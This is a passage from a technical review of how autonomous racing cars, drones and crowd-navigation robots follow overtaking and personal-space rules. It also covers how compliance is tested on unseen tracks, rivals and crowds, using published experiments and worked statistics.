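Huang and colleagues also place a tree search above a continuous planner, but their planner penalizes illegal moves instead of discarding them. It works out the paths that would follow from each sequence of moves, applies the one-motion and enough-space tests to them, and subtracts 15 points from the defender's score if the defender breaks a rule.

In each of three rounds, the attacker and the defender each aim for a position 1 metre to the left or right of the centreline, so the game has only 64 possible sequences of moves. For each sequence that the search reaches, a second program computes six-second paths for both cars. It finds one car's best path given the other's, then the other's best path in response, and repeats this until neither path changes. A program could check all 64 sequences without tree search. Larger games would need tree search,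 but Huang and colleagues say their basic version of it scales poorly to more players or rounds.

The attacker's top speed was 12 metres per second and the defender's was 10. The team drew 50 random starting positions and ran each with four combinations of who knew the rule. A driver who didn't know the rule planned as if it didn't exist. The table shows the results on a straight, with the attacker's average lead at the end (negative if it was still behind) and how often the defender broke the rule.

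| Who knows the rule | One-motion: attacker's lead | One-motion: violations | Enough-space: attacker's lead | Enough-space: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both | +4.27 m | 0% | +1.46 m | 0% |
| Only the attacker | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Only the defender | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

(The study labels the violation rates as percentages of frames, but each is a whole number of fiftieths, so they probably count runs.)

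Defenders that planned with the rule never broke it, either on the straight or in a second set of runs at a corner. This is good evidence that the planner chooses actions according to its score, but weaker evidence of how the defenders would behave in a race. The planner and the evaluation used the same test for violations, so any kind of weaving the test missed during planning would also have gone uncounted in the results. Zero violations in 50 runs is also consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6%.

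On average, the attacker got past only when both drivers knew the rule. If the defender doesn't know the rule, it blocks again and the pass fails. If the attacker doesn't know it, the attacker expects a second block, concludes that overtaking is impossible and stays behind. The defender then keeps its place with a single legal move. The pattern was the same in the corner, with average leads of 2.50 and 0.86 metres when both knew the rule and none otherwise.

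The enough-space rule was a partial exception. An attacker unaware of the rule sometimes benefited just by keeping to its lane near the edge, because the defender accounted for the requirement to leave space. This raised the average lead from −2.10 to −0.52 metres. To benefit from the one-motion rule, an attacker has to deliberately draw out the first block and then go the other way.

Defenders that planned without the one-motion rule broke it in 4% of runs against attackers that also planned without it, and in 94% against attackers that assumed the defenders would obey it. The rate rose because the informed attackers kept trying to pass, which gave the defenders a reason to block again. A low violation rate may therefore show only that no attacker put the defender under pressure, so a test of compliance needs rivals that account for the rule and try to take advantage of it.

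When only the attacker knew the rule, the program fixed all the attacker's moves before letting the defender respond. A real attacker would notice an illegal second block and could change its plan, so the 94% may not carry over to a race.

Prignoli and colleagues provide independent evidence with a different rule and a different kind of planner. In 100 simulated attempts on the Modena circuit, the defender always respected the attacker's right of way. An attacker that took this duty into account completed 96% of its passes, compared with 29% for one that ignored it. The attacker that ignored the duty tended to give up where the racing line crosses the track, because it predicted that the defender would follow the line across and close the gap, even though the defender was obliged to leave room there.

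The ignorant attackers in Prignoli and colleagues' experiment still passed fairly often, whereas those in Huang and colleagues' one-motion experiment didn't get ahead on average. The first group probably did better because they expected the defender to stay near the racing line, which leaves some openings, while Huang and colleagues' attackers expected the best possible block every time. The attacker had a faster car in both experiments, so neither shows how much the knowledge would help against an equally fast rival.

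Prignoli and colleagues keep continuous paths instead of simplifying the race into a discrete game, and they write the right-of-way rule exactly, using variables that can only be 0 or 1. One such variable records whether the attacker is within two car lengths. This avoids the gaps between checkpoints, but problems that mix these variables with continuous ones are hard to solve quickly. Their planner looked only one second ahead, and they leave tests of its speed on real cars to future work.

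### Does a longer horizon make cheating pay?

In the planner by Huang and colleagues, the defender's score is

1.1 × its own progress − the attacker's progress − 15 if it breaks a rule,

with progress in metres. The rule therefore has a price, and whether the price is high enough depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

An attacker with a clear track covers 72 metres in six seconds at 12 metres per second. If it stays stuck behind the defender throughout, it covers about 60. Blocking can therefore reduce its progress by about 12 metres, and the defender loses little by moving sideways. Since 12 is less than 15, the defender never gains overall by breaking the rule in a six-second plan at these speeds. Informed defenders would have kept the rule for that reason alone, so their perfect record doesn't show that they would keep it if breaking it gained them more.

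Each extra second adds 2 metres to what a lasting block can gain. In the best case for the defender, the gain passes 15 metres after 7.5 seconds, so a planner with an eight-second horizon could choose to break the rule. The average gain is smaller, because one legal block already delays the attacker. On the straight, the difference between a defender who obeyed the one-motion rule and one who blocked freely was 4.27 + 2.10, or about 6.4 metres. If a further block kept setting the attacker back by 2 metres a second, the average gain from an illegal one would pass 15 metres at a horizon of about 10.3 seconds.

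A faster attacker has the same effect as a longer horizon. In general, the penalty is sure to deter only if

penalty > (attacker's speed − defender's speed) × horizon.

With a penalty of 15 and a six-second horizon, this fails once the attacker is more than 2.5 metres per second faster. An attacker with a 4-metre-per-second advantage could lose up to 24 metres behind an illegal block. These figures are predictions from the formula, because the experiments don't include longer horizons or larger differences in speed. Rerunning the same 50 starts with a 12-second horizon would be an easy way to check them.

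Replanning creates another loophole. Suppose a defender blocks on the left, returns to its line and then makes a new six-second plan. If the test covers only the new plan, a block on the right counts as its first. The defender could then block once per plan and weave down the whole straight without a penalty. The kart planner avoids this because its state carries the lane-change count forward. A planner that tests whole paths can avoid it by adding the recording of the straight so far to the start of each new plan.

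The kart planner discards illegal sequences, so they can never become worthwhile, however long the horizon. But the planner has nothing to choose from if the test faults every option, which could happen when an attacker weaves behind a defender who is driving straight. With a penalty, the planner always has a plan to choose. However, this penalty is 15 whether the defender breaks the rules once or five times, so it has the same weakness as a limit that counts only the first violation in a race. Adding a penalty for each additional block would fix that.

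## Testing compliance on new tracks, rivals and crowds

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, defenders that planned with a rule never broke it, but the attacker always had the same top speed and planned in the same way. A deployed racing agent will also meet bolder and clumsier rivals, several rivals at once, and tracks it has never driven. A held-out setting is a track, rival, crowd or number of players that the agent did not encounter in training. Tests in these settings are the best evidence of whether compliance will last, but most published tests count only collisions.

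### Changing one thing at a time

The designer freezes the trained policy, measures its violations in the training conditions, and then changes one feature of the setting in each test. If violations rise, the changed feature is the likely cause.

| Change | Example | What a rise in violations suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The training track in mirror image, then a new track | The agent tied its defence to particular corners |
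| Vehicle | Tyres with 10% less grip | It doesn't allow for longer braking distances |
| Rival's style | An attacker that feints or brakes early | It expects one kind of driver |
| Number of players | Four cars instead of two | It can't keep account of several rivals |
| Rule threshold | One and a half car widths of room instead of one | It leaves only as much room as training required |

An agent can adapt to a new threshold only if it observes the threshold. If it doesn't, the test still measures how much spare room the agent leaves. Prignoli and colleagues point out that changing the distances in their right-of-way rule makes it stricter or more lenient, so a designer can score the same recordings under several versions without running new races. After testing each change alone, it is worth testing a few combinations, because some problems appear only when, for example, low grip coincides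 with a rival that brakes early.

Violations per race can mislead when the number of chances to break the rule differs between tracks, as it may have on the unseen kart track. Suppose an agent drives 100 races on its training track, has 400 chances to block illegally and takes 20 of them. On a new track with fewer straights, it has 80 chances in 100 races and takes 8. Its violations per race fall from 0.2 to 0.08, but the share of chances it takes rises from 5% to 10%.

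The designer has to define an opportunity before counting how many occur. For the one-motion rule, it could be a straight on which the defender has already moved once and the attacker is still close behind. For the enough-space rule, it could be any moment when an attacker gains the right of way and there is room on that side. Full-size leagues make part of this easier. The Indy Autonomous Challenge announces each car's assigned role by radio flag, according to *HALO* (2025). *Mission Performance* (2026) describes the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), where up to six cars now race together and a green flag permits overtaking. A log of the flags shows when passing was allowed.

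An agent's behavior also affects how many chances it gets to break the rules. One that pulls over for everybody gets none, so it will have no violations. The designer can start every agent from the same saved positions, with an attacker close behind, and report the places lost alongside the violations.

Human judges should then watch a sample of the recordings, including some that the violation test marked as clean. Suppose the test flags 20 passes out of 1,020. The judges watch all 20 and confirm 15 violations. They also watch 100 of the other 1,000 and find 4, which suggests about 40 in the full 1,000. The best estimate is then 15 + 40 = 55 violations, nearly three times the 20 flagged. The judges shouldn't know which agent or setting they are watching, and several should rule on each case, since even professional referees often disagree.

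### How much a clean record proves

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each of n independent trials, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of finishing them all without a violation. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 50 trials without a violation, a designer can say with 95% confidence only that its true violation rate is below about 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 trials without a violation.

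The trials also have to be independent. Fifty passing attempts from five races, with the same rival making ten attempts in each, may be closer to five trials than to fifty. If all the attempts in a race always had the same outcome, the upper limit would be 45%.

Detecting a difference between two settings takes more violations than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent commits no violations in 50 trials on its training track and three in 50 on a new one. If the track made no difference, all three would fall on the new track about 12% of the time. Six violations, all on the new track, would be much better evidence that the track matters, because that split would occur by chance 1.3% of the time.

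Testing one trained agent more times can't show how another agent from the same training procedure would behave. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained each learned robot three times from different random starting points and tested it in 1,250 simulated runs. Among pedestrians walking in groups, robots using an earlier method called CrowdNav++ reached their goal in 82% of runs on average, but the standard deviation between the trained copies was 15 percentage points, so a designer who trained only one copy could have badly misjudged the method.

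### Never learned, wrongly learned or beyond the agent's skill

An agent may break a rule in a new setting for any of three reasons. It may never have learned the rule. It may have learned something that coincided with the rule in training but doesn't in the new setting. Or it may have learned the rule but lack the skill to follow it there.

| Cause | Typical signs | A test that helps |
|---|---|---|
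| Rule never learned | Violations are common in training conditions too, if the agent gets the opportunity | Hide the cue that the rule depends on and see whether behaviour changes |
| Correlate learned | Violations are rare in training and cluster in particular new situations | Build cases in which the rule and the suspected correlate require different actions |
| Skill lacking | The agent begins the right manoeuvre and botches it, often with other driving errors | Make the setting easier, for example by lowering the speed |

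Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give examples of all three in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a policy for simulated road vehicles on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which an agent learns by driving among copies of itself. They then tested the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator with different roads, and watched recordings of its failures.

The policy never learned to obey stop lines. The reward had no penalty for crossing one, because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. The team built 63 scenes in Tartu in which a car on a side road with a stop line would meet a car on the main road. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited, a failure that counting collisions would have missed. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy,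 its yielding changed in only one scene.

The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and agents lost points for touching it. Some avoided the penalty by driving round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. The agents had learned to avoid the line instead of staying out of the junction, which is the rule in both Tartu and CARLA.

That accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. The other 84% arose because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. The car had usually crossed the line before the light turned red, which was legal in training, but CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction. Of the 117 recorded stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24% the car did yield, but stopped before or after the sign.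 Only the remaining 14% were dangerous. A designer should check that the test applies the same rule as the training did before looking for a fault in the agent.

The policy sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends although there was enough space to continue. It probably lacked the skill to get round them, and the team suspects that it hadn't met such bends in training. In a separate benchmark built from recorded traffic, 13% of the 56 reviewed failures happened because the car left too little room at the side when passing another vehicle. The cause of these failures is less clear. The car may have misjudged its own width, but it also had little reason to leave a comfortable gap, because its reward penalised contact and not closeness. Repeating the same passes on a wider road would help separate the two explanations.

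On one set of CARLA routes, the policy scored 2.20 for red-light violations and 0.73 for stop-sign violations, while Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, scored 0.01 and 0.00. Gigaflow had trained on CARLA maps, so its scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads. Sisask and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap because, as far as they knew, Gigaflow handled traffic lights in much the same way.

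### Drones against a champion

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test of learned racers against a human. They trained drones in simulated four-drone races, then flew them without further training on a real 75-metre track at up to 22 metres per second. One opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion.

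The reward pays for progress towards the next gate and for a high position in the race. The only rules towards others concern contact and closeness. A collision normally ends the run with a penalty that grows with speed, and a drone also loses points for coming within 20 centimetres of another. Inside that distance, the penalty at each step is

(0.01v + 1) × e^(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1),

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d the distance to the nearest rival in metres. At 20 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.04 at 15 centimetres and 1.2 at 10 centimetres, the distance that counts as a collision. A drone at that speed covers 0.4 metres in each fiftieth of a second, for which it earns up to 0.4 points. Flying 15 centimetres from a rival is therefore well worth it if it keeps the drone moving, so the term works as a last-moment collision warning and hardly protects a rival's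 room.

Geles and colleagues measured how much of a three-lap race each pilot completed before a crash ended it. In five duels with Schaepper, the learned policy completed every race, while he completed 53% of the distance on average. When he raced three drones at once, they completed 92% and he completed 58%. He finished all ten of his solo trials, so he crashed only when racing against others. He reported that falling behind early leads a human pilot to take more risks.

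The drones raced impressively, but nine races are a small sample for judging their conduct. A drone and Schaepper made contact once in the five duels and never in the four larger races. Four races without contact are consistent with a true contact rate as high as 53% per race. The drones were also ahead of him in nearly every race, so he seldom pressured them enough to make an illegal block worthwhile.

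Geles and colleagues report that the drones also learned to block opponents. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) found the same in drones rewarded for winning. Neither reward limits how often a drone may block. Geles and colleagues report collisions and completed distance on one track, so their results can't show whether a drone would obey a one-motion rule.

The simulated races are better evidence about unfamiliar rivals. One set of agents trained together in groups of four and hardly ever collided with one another, because each had settled on a racing line that suited the others. When four copies of the same agent raced, they completed only about 60% of the distance, because the agent had learned to avoid only the partners it had trained with.

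The policy used in the real races had trained against a "league" of opponents. Three quarters of the time, its opponents were earlier versions of itself, and otherwise they came from a pool of 20 fixed policies, including four that ignored other drones. In races between four copies of itself, this policy completed about 90% of the distance. Agents that had trained only against their own earlier versions did about as well with four drones, but fell behind the league policy as more were added. The league policy still completed only 56% with eight drones, twice the number in training, so varied opponents reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

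### Real cars and unseen circuits

*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues, 2025) tested an end-to-end agent on real one-tenth-scale cars. The agent had trained on 24 simulated tracks, made from six layouts in four widths, against four cars that all steered towards the widest gap ahead. It lost 25 points for a collision, which also ended the run. Driving close to a wall or another car also reduced its reward for progress, by about 2% at 0.6 metres, 35% at 0.5 metres and 68% at 0.4 metres.

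On a new simulated track, this agent passed its rival in 88% of 300 runs, compared with 55% for an agent trained without rivals. All the other runs ended in crashes, so the better agent still crashed in about one run in eight. On a real track, the success rates were 87% and 56%. The agent trained against only one kind of rival but could also pass two learned rivals, which suggests that it had learned more than the first rival's behavior.

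The rivals made the test easier than a real race. On the real track, they drove at no more than half the agent's top speed. All the methods also did better against learned rivals than against the gap-seeking one, because the learned rivals helped to avoid contact while being passed. A good passing record can therefore reflect the other driver's cooperation. Steiner and colleagues did not test a limit on blocking or a duty to leave room for a car alongside.

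*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for full-size cars, trained on one layout of the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi. A learned model, built partly from real racing data, predicts how rivals would respond to 36 possible paths, and the agent picks the best one. Without further training, it succeeded in close to 90% of 20-second encounters on three other circuits in simulation. This is good evidence that skill in traffic can carry over to a new layout. The measures of conduct are again success and collisions, so squeezing an attacker off the track without contact might not affect them.

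The first A2RL event, in April 2024, had a rule that required the leader to leave available space once a rival was close and far enough to one side, like the right-of-way rule by Prignoli and colleagues. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning car, which used a hand-written planner. The planner ignored any rival inside a virtual cone behind its own car, but had to take a rival into account once it left the cone by pulling out to one side nearby. When attacking, the software assumed that the leader would keep its distance from the edge of the track.

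This didn't prevent a crash in an earlier round. The software predicted that the car ahead would drive on to the apex and planned to follow it through the corner, but the rival braked earlier. The software had correctly worked out which car had the right to the corner, but its prediction wasn't accurate enough to act on that. The team then ran many simulations of passing manoeuvres with different settings, and the car won the four-car final with a clean pass on the inside. The team doesn't report how often cars gave each other the required space, so the event shows that such a rule can work in a race but not how reliably.

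### Personal distance in crowds

A robot that moves among pedestrians has a duty much like the enough-space rule, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. Designers usually turn personal distance into a number by drawing a circle around each person. In the work of Yao and colleagues, the robot intrudes when the distance between its centre and the person's is less than

robot's radius + person's radius + 0.25 metres.

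The robot's radius is 0.2 metres, so the limit for a person with a radius of 0.4 metres is 0.85 metres. A robot 0.75 metres away intrudes by 0.1 metres. The cost at each step is 2.5 times the deepest intrusion, or 0.25 in this case.

People move, so the robot must also keep clear of where they are about to be. A prediction program estimates each person's next few positions, and the robot draws a second set of circles around the first two. In place of the fixed 0.25 metres, these circles use an estimate q of how wrong the prediction may be. After each step, the program compares the person's actual position with the earlier prediction and updates

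q ← q + γ(miss − 0.1),

where miss is 1 if the error was larger than q and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ at 0.1, q grows by 9 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after a hit. It stays level on average when one prediction in ten misses, so the circles contain the true position about 90% of the time. This is adaptive conformal inference. (The full version runs three values of γ at once and favours whichever has worked best.) When someone starts to move unpredictably, their circle grows and the robot gives them more room.

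The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 20 for a collision and earns 2 for each metre of progress. Total intrusion has a separate limit, which training enforces with an adjustable multiplier. The team compared this robot with one that had the error estimates but no intrusion limit, and one that had neither. All three trained among 20 simulated people who ignored them. The tests introduced people who could walk at up to 2 metres per second (twice the robot's top speed), followed a different model of walking, or moved in tight groups.

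| Robot | Measure | As in training | A fifth of people rushing | Different walking model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimates and limit | Runs with a collision | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| | Time spent intruding | 2.7% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Error estimates only | Runs with a collision | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| | Time spent intruding | 8.8% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
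| Neither | Runs with a collision | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| | Time spent intruding | 10.6% | 18.2% | 10.0% | 20.2% |

(Intruding here means entering space that a person really did go on to occupy, whatever the robot had predicted.)

The limit on intrusions helped more than the error estimates alone. The robot with both had the fewest collisions in every setting and was the only one that coped well with groups. But it was slower, taking 17.5 seconds to reach its goal in familiar conditions, compared with 12.9 for the robot with neither.

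Rushing pedestrians still more than quadrupled the robot's collision rate. That was a larger proportional rise than the other two had, although its rate remained about half of theirs. It also spent more time intruding, about as much as a robot trained with a limit two and a half times as loose did in familiar crowds. So the robot exceeded its limit in the new conditions, even though it was adjusting its error estimates as it went.

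All the robots did better with the walking model they hadn't trained on, because people in that model keep further apart and turn less sharply. A held-out setting can be easier than training, and a designer who tested only this one would have concluded that the robots handled unfamiliar walking behavior perfectly.

A robot can also keep its distance most of the time and still collide often. A robot using ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance formula, spent only 1.1% of its time intruding on others' personal space in familiar conditions, less than any of the learned robots, yet it collided in 28% of runs.

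The team also trained robots among people who stepped aside for them. Those robots collided in 0.9% of runs when people continued to step aside, and in 49.5% when people didn't. Robots trained among people who ignored them collided in 0.1% of runs when people stepped aside and 2.9% when they didn't. The first group had learned that a path towards a person soon clears, which was true in training but not when people didn't step aside. Sisask and colleagues saw something similar on the road, where their policy pulled out to pass with another car approaching, and both cars stopped and stayed there.

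Their policy was also inconsistent at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and cut across in front of them in 15%. It was not rewarded for letting anyone cross and received no label distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles. It seems to have treated people mainly as obstacles, which may explain why it often didn't stop for those still waiting at the kerb, out of its way.

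Yao and colleagues also demonstrated their robot outdoors among real people, where it slowed down and passed behind someone crossing its path, but they did not count violations there. *CoCoNav* (2026) and *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) continue the work on conformal methods for crowds.

### Limits that hold in training and fail afterwards

The clearest test of constrained reinforcement learning after a change in conditions comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin and meals for simulated people with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient, then advised nine others with the same age group and type of diabetes but different responses to insulin. The safety targets were blood sugar in the healthy range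 more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk score below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the patient they had trained on, but none met either target for the new patients. For these seven, time in the healthy range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%. They use quite different methods to enforce a limit, including adjustable multipliers, so changing the algorithm is unlikely to be enough. The eighth, PCPO, kept blood sugar in range only 37% of the time in training and 39% afterwards. Its performance changed little between settings because it had never learned the task.

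The tests ran for seven days, but training runs lasted one. If the tests on the training patient were also shorter, some of the drop could come from the longer runs, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time. The study also has no other agents, so it is evidence about limits in general, not about conduct towards a rival. Girgis and colleagues' driving model also did worse on at-fault collisions when its scenes changed.

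Kwon and colleagues then added an action filter that predicts each patient's blood sugar over the next two hours. It adapts to a new patient by combining several learned patterns to match that person's recent readings, and it makes the agent much less likely to choose actions that lead to a predicted violation. The filter also includes a margin for prediction error. If readings below 70 are dangerous and the prediction is at most 10 too high with 95% probability, then an action whose predicted minimum is at least 80 is safe with 95% probability. A racing filter also needs a margin for its errors, and this is one way to set it.

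For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the filter raised the share of time that blood sugar was in range from 79% to 93% for the agent trained with the Lagrangian method PPO-Lag. The gains for other patients and algorithms were mostly smaller. PCPO barely improved, because the filter mostly chooses among actions the agent already favours. A simpler filter with fixed thresholds often made results worse. Its strong corrections for high blood sugar caused low blood sugar, which led to extra food and another correction.

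### What the successful agents had in common

Good behaviour carried over best when training had varied the feature that the test changed, or had been harsher than the test. Steiner and colleagues varied the track during training and then tested on a new one. Geles and colleagues included opponents in training that ignored everyone else, and Yao and colleagues trained agents among people who never gave way. The diabetes agents were trained on a single patient and failed with others.

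Two of these studies compared training partners directly, which makes the pattern more convincing. Robots trained among people who ignored them were far safer than robots trained among people who stepped aside, and drones trained in a mixed league coped better with a larger field than drones trained by self-play alone. Harsher partners aren't always better, though, and Sophy, for example, became timid after training against crash-prone drivers. The pedestrians who ignored the robot were difficult but avoidable, so it could still learn which of its actions kept it safe.

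The successful agents also followed rules that were easy to carry over. Contact and closeness mean the same thing on every track, and an agent can observe them when they matter. The one-motion rule, however, depends on what the defender did earlier on the straight, and none of these studies tested it in a new setting. A designer could test this by adapting the pedestrian experiment, training some defenders against attackers that give up after the first block and others against attackers that switch sides, then testing each group against both kinds of attacker.
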